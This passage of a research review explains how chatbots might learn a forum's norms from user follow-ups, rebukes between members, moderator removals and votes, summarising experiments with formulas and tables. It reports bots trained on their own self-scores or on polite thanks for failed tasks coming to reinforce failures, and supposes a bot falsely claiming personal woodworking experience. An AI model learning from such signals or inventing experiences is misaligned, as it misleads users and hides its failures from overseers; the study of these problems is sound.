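| Olmo3-7B (SFT) | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B (DPO) | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

The smallest model's loss on maths and coding was the only decline of more than 0.1 points on any of the tests, including those of creative writing and general knowledge that the table leaves out. Most of the gains are small, but they seem to come from the follow-up messages, because when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. When they replaced the selected conversations with 14,000 random ones from WildChat, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, about half as much as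 before, and lost 0.6 on maths and coding.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a model fits in with a particular community. One experiment comes closer, using a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers suitable for a beginner. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the experimenters reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style, which is encouraging for a bot whose community might change its norms. But the simulated user commented on the style of every reply, which real forum members would not do.

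The method has to cope with messages that are not feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at examples where the user changed the subject. In one, the model had drafted an email to a colleague and the user then asked for the product of 27 and 4. The advantages were close to zero throughout the email, so the update would hardly have changed the model. When a user instead asked for a more formal draft, words like "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. Unrelated messages sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on could weakly reinforce it. There were only a couple of dozen illustrative examples, too few to show how often that happens.

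### When the log-ratio amounts to a reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also ask when the method can be said to maximise what the user wants. They make two assumptions, which they describe as idealised. The first is that users choose their next message in proportion to how common it is and to the exponential of a hidden reward:

$$p(o \mid x,y) \propto p(o \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y,o)\big)$$

The second is that the model treats the message as evidence about which reply it should have given, and updates exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes:

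$$\pi(y \mid x,o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,y)$$

Under the second assumption, the log-ratio for a whole reply equals $\log p(o \mid x,y) - \log p(o \mid x)$. Substituting the first assumption and averaging over the messages that the user might send gives

$$\mathbb{E}_o\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average hidden reward of the reply and $Z$ is the normalising term from the first assumption. The method would then be raising the user's reward without ever having measured it.

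This is weaker support than it looks, so the case for the method rests on the experiments. $Z$ depends on the reply, so a higher reward does not necessarily mean a higher log-ratio. The assumptions also fit complaints badly. People are much more likely to write "I said yes or no only" after a reply that broke the instruction than after one that followed it. A model that applied Bayes' rule exactly would therefore treat the complaint as evidence for the bad reply and make that reply more probable. In practice its probability falls, presumably because the model is prompted to use the message as a guide.

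### Whether the words add anything to the verdict

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in most of the logs, write replacements for replies that users had complained about. They gave it only the user's original request for one set of replacements, and added the old reply and the complaint for the other. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each set. With replacements for WildChat replies, including the complaints helped on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, where one model scored 6.86 with them and 6.38 without. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, including the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons, at worst from 51.7 to 31.8.

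Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users had already spelled out what they wanted. A model trained to satisfy unspoken wishes may follow stated ones less closely. If so, complaints are most useful for requests that leave a lot unsaid, such as a newcomer's forum post. The newcomer doesn't know the local expectations, so they can't state them.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such poor results come partly from how researchers measure success. They planted errors in good answers and had two models revise them with and without feedback. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 78 per cent of the errors with feedback and 43 per cent without it. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 96 per cent with feedback and 86 per cent without it. Complaints from real conversations raised the smaller model's success rate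 from 26 to 53 per cent and the larger model's from 70 to 89 per cent.

The researchers then selected the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and had a language model compare the two revisions. It preferred the corrected revision in only 54 per cent of the smaller model's cases and 34 per cent of the larger model's. A judge of this kind tends to miss errors that the model being judged could not find by itself, which are the errors where a user's complaint is most useful.

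The results with planted errors are more convincing. For the real conversations, a revision counted as a fix if it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has seen the complaint, and human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any model on the revised answers, so they show that complaints contain useful information but not how much of it a model would retain after training.

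The same study also found that more detailed feedback led to more corrections. In a smaller sample, Qwen3-8B fixed 49 per cent of the planted errors with no feedback, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what was wrong and 81 per cent when told how to fix it. Saying only that something is wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs-down, produced roughly a third of the improvement that full feedback did.

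### Polite thanks for a failed attempt

So far the main difficulty has been extracting a user's meaning. But a sincere user can also give the wrong impression, out of politeness or because they don't know that the bot has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model learns from such reactions every night. The study ran 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year. Each simulated day, a small model carried out 30 tasks, usually purchases in an online shop called WebShop. At night, it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model.

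Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge. The scores below are averages out of 100 on shopping tasks kept out of training, measured after 14 days. A model that never learned scored 14.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own check of the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's intended verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model's review of its own attempt | 27 |
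| Self with the user's words | The same review, with the user's reaction added | 23 |
| Frozen reader, first version | A separate model's reading of the user's reaction | 40 |

The frozen reader's score comes from a second run with the same kind of simulated user. This reader is a small model that is given the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but never the bot's work or its result. It stays fixed throughout a life, so the learning model cannot change the standard used to score it. Models that scored themselves improved for about a week and then got worse. In the year-long version, the self-scoring models that were also given the user's words peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

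These first users reacted bluntly. Kongsilp then introduced more realistic users, who sometimes thanked the bot for trying and left, and trained a second version of the reader on a larger model's judgements. In one case, a customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the bot bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying to help and left. The reader gave this its top score with 92 per cent confidence, so the failed attempt became an example for the bot to learn from.

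Three of the five lives with this reader collapsed after the first night, meaning that the bot stopped buying things, and finished with scores between 0 and 3. Each had learned that night from one to three polite farewells that the reader had misclassified as successes. A life with a frozen reader accepted at most six lessons on its first night, so one mistake could make up most of the training. The bot learned to end a search without buying, which produced more failures and more polite thanks, and in the end at least 96 per cent of the lessons in these three lives were failed attempts. The successful lives mostly learned to complete a purchase, and a subtler skill might deteriorate differently.

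The third version of the reader first decides whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and then whether that verdict is good or bad. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1 per cent of polite farewells and complaints for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version, but it also missed more real approval. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, while the lives judged by the true outcome learned from about twenty. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline. The third version was built after the second had failed, and its instructions included an example very like the loafers case, so its success with these users is not an independent test.

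Across the 97 two-week shopping lives that learned anything, the share of failures among a life's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. But the causation runs both ways, since a collapsed bot can only produce more failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the lives started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives with a frozen reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven finished at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything.

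### Users who cannot see the result

Better reading of reactions can't help when the user is misinformed. Kongsilp also ran his models through a customer-service test where the result is recorded in a database that the customer never sees. One customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights. The bot didn't complete the task, but the customer thought it had and sincerely thanked it. The third version of the reader interpreted such thanks correctly, but about 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted as lessons were still failures.

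The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23 per cent of tasks at the start and 4 per cent after 30 days of learning from these reactions. When it learned only from true successes, most of which came from one type of task, it still fell to 13 per cent. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be chance. The smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, accepted few lessons and did slightly better learning from the reader than from the true outcome. The experiment shows clearly that grateful customers can fill the training data with failures, but it is less clear how much of the decline those failures caused.

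All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and his models were tiny by current standards. A larger model might judge its own work better, but unless it could check the database, it would know no more than the customer about a hidden result.

Forum members can see the bot's tone for themselves, so those who rebuke it for mocking a beginner know what happened. They are less able to judge its advice about glue, since a weak joint may hold for a year. A beginner who writes "thanks, that's really helpful" has usually not yet tried the advice. Such reactions are better evidence about the bot's tone than about its woodworking advice, and on a forum with polite members, politeness may make both seem better than they are.

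### How far a correction should reach

An accurate complaint can still do harm if the bot applies it too widely. In one example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta may want bacon. The researchers had a model sort real complaints and corrections, and the model classified only 48 per cent as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

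Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each user message into parts and sort the parts into three types. A part is a necessary correction if every fully correct answer to the original request must have the property the user mentions, and the model should learn that property as a default. A part is an optional refinement if only some correct answers have the property, and the model should apply it only where it fits. Anything else, such as a new request or a remark too vague to act on, is unusable and produces no update. In real conversations, about 19 per cent of the parts were necessary corrections, 43 per cent optional refinements and 38 per cent unusable.

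The system has two adapters. The first learns the necessary corrections through the hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, with only those corrections in the prompt. The second reads the request and the first adapter's draft, then either keeps the draft or states what to change. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, the system raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, whereas hindsight training on whole messages raised it to only 49.6. For a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, training on whole messages lowered the score from 49.8 to 48.7, while the two-adapter system raised it to 53.2. The Mistral model scored 51.1 when the first adapter was trained on both necessary and optional changes.

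Feedback from real users helped less than feedback from simulated users. Li and colleagues judged the first piece of feedback fully usable in 97 per cent of the simulated tasks but in only 50 per cent of the real ones. Training the Mistral model on real conversations raised its win rate against the original logged replies by about one percentage point, although the model gained more on tests of instruction following and general helpfulness. The gains seen with simulated users, including those in the hindsight and memory experiments, may therefore be smaller on a live forum.

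This scheme would split the member's reply at the start of this section into two parts. "Saw on the waste side of the line" is a necessary correction if cutting on the wrong side caused the gaps. "Leave out the jokes about his joint" is an optional refinement, because a reply can mock the joint and still explain the gaps correctly. The second adapter would then have to determine when the objection to jokes applies. That suits a norm that protects beginners and lets regulars tease each other, as long as the bot can tell from the thread which of them it is talking to.

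## Inferring rules from sanctions between users

The methods described so far all start from something the bot wrote. In the observed channel, a long-standing member makes the kindling joke, two other members rebuke him, and the bot only reads the exchange. To learn from it, the software has to infer what the two members objected to and whether they would object to the same thing from a bot.

### From somebody else's rebuke to the bot's next reply

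*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. A bot on a forum would need to complete five steps: notice that a sanction has occurred, identify its target and the behaviour that prompted it, infer the rule and the context where it applies, decide whether the rule applies to the bot, and change its own behaviour accordingly. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the bot would learn the right lesson only about 59 per cent of the time.

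An open rebuke is easy to notice, but members might instead stop answering the joker's questions. People often sanction through silence, avoidance or exclusion, as Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room*, and online communities often remove or ignore a post without explaining why. Software that looks only for angry words would miss these sanctions, but treating every unanswered post as a sanction would wrongly include posts that got no reply because they were made late at night.

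The chatbot may link a rebuke to the wrong post when a thread is disorganised. Suppose the rebuke appears below the joke, a post recommending the wrong glue and an advertisement for saws. Unless the members quote the post they are answering, the chatbot may treat the rebuke as a response to the advertisement. Even if it identifies the right post, the members could be objecting to any of several things about it.

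The rule is therefore uncertain too. The forum may forbid mocking beginners, forbid off-topic jokes or expect all criticism to come with advice. The rule may also apply only in the beginners' section. Some rules don't apply to bots. For example, a bot has no workshop, so it can't follow a rule that members must post a photograph of their own work before they criticise anyone else's.

Finally, a bot can infer the right rule and still break it. A memory system might save a note against mocking beginners but fail to retrieve it when the next beginner posts a chair instead of a joint. Or the bot might overcorrect and stop joking with the regulars, who enjoyed it.

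### What it means to be sensitive to a sanction

Leibo and colleagues give a formal definition of the result that these steps should produce. An actor with memory $m$ observes a situation $o$ and takes action $a$ with some probability. Its memory contains a record of some person $j$ doing something similar, $\tilde{a}$, in a similar situation. Now imagine a second memory, $m'$, which is identical except that the record also shows person $i$ responding with a sanction $s$:

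$$[\,j : \tilde{a}\,] \;\rightarrow\; [\,j : \tilde{a},\; i : s\,]$$

The actor is sensitive to this sanction if

$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m).$$

The inequality is reversed for approval. Two utterances count as similar if swapping one for the other hardly changes what the model predicts next. Leibo and colleagues (2026) use the same idea, but add new memories of sanctioned acts instead of editing an old one.

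Suppose a beginner posts a crooked drawer. If the bot remembers only the kindling joke, it makes a similar one with probability 0.05. If it also remembers the two rebukes, the probability falls to 0.01, so the bot is sensitive to them. The person $j$ can be anyone, so the definition covers both channels. Researchers can test for this sensitivity by giving a model the same thread with and without the rebukes and comparing the probabilities.

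The definition is easy to meet, though. A bot would satisfy it if its probability fell only from 0.05 to 0.049, or if it stopped making jokes altogether.

The designer of a scalar reward decides in advance that −1 counts against a reply. A sanction between users is part of the text the model reads, so the model has to know the community's conventions to tell whether it expresses approval or disapproval. The model can also reinterpret the sanction if it later learns, for example, that the joker and the beginner are brothers who tease each other constantly. It can't do the same with a −1 that training has already used to update its weights.

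This flexibility depends on the model already understanding the conventions. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms by observing sanctions if they know which actions are sanctions and complete patterns much as everyone else does.

### Agents that learn what their group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built a system that learns from sanctions against others. Its agents play simple video games and have no language. The games are Markov games, in which each player sees part of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward, and all the players' actions together determine the world's next state.

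The researchers added public sanctions to this standard framework. Player $i$ has a sanctioning opportunity towards player $j$ whenever $j$ is within range of $i$'s "zapping" beam. If $i$ zaps $j$, the game records disapproval. If $i$ could have zapped $j$ but didn't, the game records approval. After each step, every player receives a list of these opportunities in the form

$$(i,\, j,\, c,\, z),$$

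where $c$ is what $i$ saw just before deciding, and $z$ is 1 for a zap and 0 otherwise. Players never learn each other's rewards.

Each agent uses the list to train a classifier, $\Psi$, which estimates the probability that somebody in the group would punish what is happening in $c$. Over $M$ opportunities, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \Big[z \log \Psi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big)\Big].$$

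If the classifier predicts a zap with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 when a zap follows and 2.3 when it doesn't. The agent thus builds a model of what the group disapproves of, even if nobody has ever zapped it.

The agents also have a motive to punish in line with the group. On top of the game's own rewards, an agent receives

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c) < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap.} \end{cases}$$

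In the main experiments, the penalty $\beta$ was twice the bonus $\alpha$, so an agent lost more from a zap that the group would not support than it gained from a supported one.

This formula does not reward an agent for obeying the norm itself. Agents learn to obey to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark remains removes the player for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points. Although the classifier learns from sanctions against any player, an agent's own compliance depends largely on the punishments it receives. A forum bot built in exactly this way might learn to scold members for mocking beginners before it learned not to mock them itself.

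Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games where a group does best if its members work and agree on what to work on. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everybody gains if the group settles on one. But half the players get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, half get twice as much from green, and all would rather eat than plant. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if players concentrate on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each player would rather leave the cleaning to others. Players take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned, and turn grey if they have been eating instead, so a single image shows who is free-riding.

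The researchers ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times, and compared the new agents with ones that lacked the classifier and the motive to punish with the group. Groups of the new agents were more likely to settle on one berry colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more even after losses from punishment. They zapped about as often as the other groups in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour rather than from punishing less.

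The rule a group came to enforce depended partly on chance. If its members happened to plant a lot of blue berries early on and punish free-riders, the classifiers learned this pattern and the agents reinforced it. Some groups ended up growing mostly blue berries, even though blue was no player's favourite colour.

In one variation, each agent trained its classifier only on sanctions within its own view. These groups did better than groups without classifiers, but not as well as groups with the public list. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that they did worse than the public-list groups because each agent had fewer examples. A forum bot would have an advantage because it can read every public thread.

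A more serious problem appeared when the researchers kept training the classifiers beyond 50 million steps, the cutoff in the main experiments. The group's earnings rose early and then fell quickly. The researchers could not establish the cause, but one possibility is that once agents stopped doing what the group punished, the classifiers received no more examples of it and no longer classified it as forbidden, and then the behaviour came back.

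A bot that keeps training on a well-behaved forum could forget the rule against mocking beginners, because when nobody mocks them, nobody gets rebuked for it. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that learning from signs of violation is difficult, if not impossible, when nearly everyone complies. Stopping the training would preserve the rule, but it would also keep the bot from adapting if the norm changed. Keeping old rebukes in the training data seems better, provided that developers remove them when the forum's norm changes.

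The coloured players also make the problem much easier than it would be on a forum. The classifier saw one image at a time, so it could learn only norms with a visible cue in that image. A mocking post has no such cue, because whether a remark counts as mockery depends on the words, who the people are and what they said earlier in the thread.

### Weighing several possible rules

The classifier does not produce explicit rules. Another approach starts with a list of possible rules and infers which of them best explain what people do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys earlier work that uses Bayesian methods for this. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies the approach in a game that combines elements of several simulated worlds, including an earlier version of the cleaning game.

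Their learner had 68 candidate rules. Some were prohibitions, such as not entering a square with apples in another player's territory, and others were obligations, such as cleaning the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty. The learner assumed that all players might be following a shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. For each rule, it compared what the players did with how a player who knew the rule would plan. If a player walked around apples it would have benefited from taking, the learner raised the probability of a rule against taking them.

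The learner watched three experienced players who followed five of the rules, and learned most of them within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps agents need to learn norms by trial and error. The learner was this fast partly because it was given a list of possible rules that included the correct ones.

The learner also picked up many rules that did not exist. By the end of a run, it was at least 95 per cent confident of 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it was that confident about were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, because the players cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. It also remained doubtful about a real rule, the obligation to pay the cleaner in apples, because players often failed to catch the cleaner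 in time.

These experiments contained no sanctions, and agents had a built-in desire to follow whatever rules they inferred. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explain in their discussion that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists, and also a motive to comply for an agent that would rather not be punished. They add that the motive matters less for machines, since designers can often build them to want to comply. A forum bot therefore mainly needs sanctions as evidence of the forum's norms.

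Suppose the bot considers three possibilities. The forum has a rule against mocking beginners, with probability 0.25, or a rule against off-topic jokes, also with probability 0.25, or no relevant rule, with probability 0.5. When somebody breaks a rule, members rebuke them with probability 0.6. When nobody has broken a rule, somebody still complains with probability 0.05, perhaps because they are in a bad mood. Bayes' rule says that

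$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{event}) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times P(\text{event} \mid \text{rule}).$$

First, a member makes a joke that mocks a beginner and strays from the topic, and others rebuke him. The weights of the three possibilities are $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ and $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08. It is now fairly certain that there is a rule, but the two candidate rules are equally likely.

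Next, another member makes an off-topic joke that mocks nobody, and no one objects. This silence would have a probability of 0.4 if the forum had a rule against off-topic jokes, and 0.95 under either of the other possibilities.

| Possibility | At the start | After the rebuked joke | After the tolerated joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mocking beginners | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| No off-topic jokes | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
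| No relevant rule | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The bot can infer what the rebuke was about by comparing the rebuked message with the joke that nobody minded. A system that saves only rebukes therefore loses evidence it needs, because tolerated behaviour also helps reveal the rule. For the same reason, the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study learned from every chance to punish that went unused.

But even a hundred tolerated jokes like this one wouldn't settle the matter. They would nearly rule out the ban on off-topic jokes, but the rule against mockery would remain exactly six times as probable as no rule, because both predict that members won't object to these jokes. The bot needs to see how members respond when somebody mocks a beginner while staying on topic. If they rebuke that joke as well, the probability of the rule against mockery rises from 0.63 to 0.95.

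A chatbot can learn little from silence if members rarely rebuke violations. Suppose that members of a more reserved forum rebuke only a tenth of them. After the same rebuked joke, all three possibilities would have a probability of one third, and the tolerated joke would barely change them, to 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Silence after a post that nobody read is even less informative. In the video games, the researchers could count an approval only when a player was in range. A forum bot would need similar evidence, such as view counts, that members saw a post and let it pass.

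The example also shows one reason the learner in the apple game acquired too many rules. To save computation, it updated its belief in each rule separately, so evidence for one rule could not reduce its belief in a competing one. A forum bot that compared each rule only with its absence would raise its belief in both rules to 0.8 after the first rebuke alone, and would then avoid off-topic jokes as well as mockery.

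### Why the direct update does not carry over

It might seem simpler to skip the rules and treat the member's joke as if the bot had written it, with a negative reward. The difficulty is that the usual update assumes the text came from the bot. For a policy $\pi$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, the direction that raises the average reward fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

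The average on the right is over replies drawn from the bot's own policy. Forum members' posts come from a different distribution, $\mu$, so averaging over them gives a different direction. Following that direction makes the bot more or less likely to write what the members wrote, but may not improve what the bot usually writes.

In principle, multiplying each term by $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ corrects for this. But nobody knows $\mu(y \mid x)$, the probability that the long-standing member would make that joke. The ratio also varies widely, because small differences multiply over a whole post. If he would have chosen each of 15 tokens with probability 0.3 and the bot would have chosen each with probability 0.2, the ratio is $(0.2/0.3)^{15}$, or about 0.002, so the post would get almost no weight.

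Without the correction, the update would lower the probability of a joke that the bot might never have made. The update also doesn't determine what the bot will write instead, which could be a different joke about the same joint. When the bot learns from its own replies, users can object to the new joke in the next round, but here nobody has judged anything the bot wrote.

A mild mismatch may do little harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained their models on users' reactions to replies by other chatbots, and the models mostly improved. But that mismatch was mild because chatbots write much more like one another than like a woodworker who has known half the forum for twenty years. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the problem by training their classifier on everyone's conduct but each agent's policy on its own actions.

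### Three ways to use the members' exchange

**Memory.** The bot's memory can store the joke with its rebukes, or a rule inferred from them. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't matter who wrote the joke. Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeated examples can later pass from memory into the weights, much as the brain is thought to consolidate memories during sleep. They would still keep in memory examples of rare exceptions and of patterns that depend heavily on context, because these are hard to learn in the weights. On the forum, a good candidate for memory would be the exception that lets two old friends insult each other.

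Memory works only if the model draws the right conclusion from what it reads. Wynn and colleagues tested a newcomer model in a community that answered only those who followed a hidden norm. The newcomer was given a record of its last ten debates with the community, but it seldom learned to follow the norm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *NormGym* that current models also struggle to learn from sanctions that others receive.

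Developers can train a classifier on members' posts to predict which ones other members will rebuke, and then apply it to the bot's drafts. If a draft scores badly, the bot writes another. The score can also serve as a training reward, and the standard update then works again because the bot wrote the drafts being scored.

Such a classifier has to account for how rare rebukes are. Suppose members rebuke 1 per cent of all posts but 30 per cent of those that mock beginners. An accurate classifier would give a mocking post a score of 0.3, so a filter that rejected only posts scoring above 0.5 would let it through. Vinitsky and colleagues sampled punished and unpunished events separately and gave the two groups equal weight in training. With the same weighting, the mocking post would score about 0.98. This score would reflect how much more common such posts are among rebuked posts than among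 the rest, rather than the chance of a rebuke.

The classifier may still misjudge drafts unlike anything members write. Its training examples include no member giving a flawless 800-word answer to a one-line question, so it has no basis for predicting that people will find one irritating.

Wynn and colleagues tested components that edit a draft instead of scoring it. One rewrites the newcomer's message to resemble messages from established members. Another describes the norm, then edits the message to comply. A contrastive version looks for differences between established members' messages and those that led the community to shun the newcomer. On the forum, this version could compare tolerated posts with rebuked ones from any member. All of these components followed norms better than memory alone, but how well they worked depended heavily on the norm and the model doing the editing.

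**Fine-tuning on members' behaviour.** Developers can also train the bot to imitate posts that members approved of and avoid posts that they rebuked. Methods such as KTO accept separate good and bad examples, which the bot need not have written. Leibo and colleagues expect that a community would not need a prohibitive amount of data if the data were of high quality.

This makes the training possible, but the mismatch remains. The rebuked posts may teach the bot to avoid sentences it would rarely have written, and do little to change the ways in which it is rude. The approved posts teach it much besides the norm, because members write from their own lives and woodworking experience. A bot that imitated them closely might be kind to the beginner, explain how to mark out the joint, and falsely add that its own first dovetails were just as bad.

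## Moderation records, votes and group threads as training data

A bot that learns from sanctions between members needs records of them, and a forum that has run for a few years has plenty. Suppose the kindling joke stayed up for an hour before a moderator removed it. It could have left all of these traces:

| Trace | Who leaves it | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed comment | A moderator, or a filter that moderators set up | Somebody with authority thought it broke a rule | Which rule, unless they explain |
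| Ban | A moderator | The member's conduct went beyond what the forum tolerates | Which posts counted, and how much |
| Vote | Any reader with an account | Some readers liked or disliked the post | Their reasons, and how many people saw it |
| Rebuke in a reply | Any member | Often the fault, and sometimes the remedy | Whether other members agree |
| Silence | Nobody in particular | At most a lack of interest | Whether anybody read the post |

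A ban applies to a person, often after several offences, so software has to infer which posts led to it. Moderators' explanations of their removals would be much easier to learn from, but *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that only a few communities provide them. Most research therefore uses removals and votes, which are plentiful and already attached to a particular text.

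### What removals reveal about the rules

Kim and colleagues used an archive of about 2.8 million comments that moderators removed from 100 large Reddit communities between May 2016 and March 2017. Removed comments normally disappear, so the archive's compilers copied comments as they appeared and checked a day later which ones were gone. Kim and colleagues added an equal number of comments that had stayed up in each community, and trained a separate classifier for each of 97 communities.

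The classifier is designed to show which phrases lead to removal. During training, it cuts each comment into two pieces at random, scores each piece separately and adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. Once trained, it can score a short phrase on its own. On the woodworking forum, it might give "good kindling" a high score and "your joint" a low one.

The table compares this classifier with others by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen removed comment above a randomly chosen kept one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

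| Model | What it had to go on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model | Past removals in the same community | 0.90 |
| Phrase classifier, comment in two pieces | Past removals in the same community | 0.89 |
| Phrase classifier, three words at a time | Past removals in the same community | 0.83 |
| BERT | Past removals pooled from 60 communities | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | The community's name | 0.72 |
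| ChatGPT | The community's written rules | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | Neither | 0.59 |

ChatGPT did no better when given the community's written rules than when given only its name. Kim and colleagues suggest that it already recognised common offences such as insults and spam, and that the official wording of more specific rules often doesn't show how moderators apply them. Newer models might do better, but they would have the same wording.

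In a fantasy football community, the phrase "should I use" strongly predicted that a comment would be removed, probably because a rule there forbids separate threads about a member's own team. A bot that learned to avoid the phrase would not have learned the rule. The data didn't include the surrounding thread, so the researchers couldn't check whether those comments had broken the rule.

The word "mod" is an extreme example of such a shortcut. Moderators often remove complaints about moderation, so Kim and colleagues tested 60 classifiers on 50 generated comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone. Sixteen of the classifiers predicted removal for all 50. In 16 per cent of communities, moderators had removed over 90 per cent of the comments in the dataset that contained the word. But half of all comments in the dataset had been removed, compared with about 5 per cent on Reddit.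 If the 90 per cent figure comes from this balanced data, correcting for the difference means multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 by 5/95, which gives a real removal rate of about 32 per cent. That is still six times the average, but most comments containing the word would have stayed up.

Although the written rules were little help to ChatGPT, people can put much of what moderators enforce into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models study past decisions and propose criteria to predict them, then compared a model that used only these criteria with one that also learned from the full text. For removals from a joke forum, the criteria alone reached an AUC of 0.904, and the fuller model reached 0.923. For upvotes on a story-writing forum, the figures were 0.665 and 0.792, so the criteria captured only 57 per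 cent of the fuller model's improvement over guessing. A forum could therefore draft a usable list of grounds for removal from its moderation log, even if its official rules are too vague, but it would have more trouble writing down what makes members admire a post.

The kept posts can distort the results as much as the removed ones. Spangher and colleagues used part of the same Reddit archive and at first compared eleven months of removed posts with kept posts from only a few days. Their model could partly tell the two groups apart by the news events they mentioned. When they spread the kept posts over the same eleven months, the model's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.03. Kim and colleagues took their kept comments only from October and November 2016, so a similar mismatch may have slightly inflated their results. A woodworking bot trained on ten years of removed posts and one month of recent kept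 posts might learn to associate older topics, such as discontinued saws, with removal.

### What votes reveal, and what they reward

Removals show what a community forbids, while upvotes are supposed to show what it values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise valued comments, using 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. It counted a comment as valued if its score, upvotes minus downvotes, was in the top 5 per cent for its community. It drew the comparison group from the bottom 70 per cent and left out everything in between.

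The best model was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which reached an AUC of 0.74 when trained separately on each community. Gemma, a 4-billion-parameter model, reached 0.65 after training on the comments alone and 0.71 when it also had the community's description and the comment being answered. Without this training, GPT-4o scored 0.58 from the comment alone and 0.62 with the same extra context. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, scored lower still, and asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. These are no longer leading models, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

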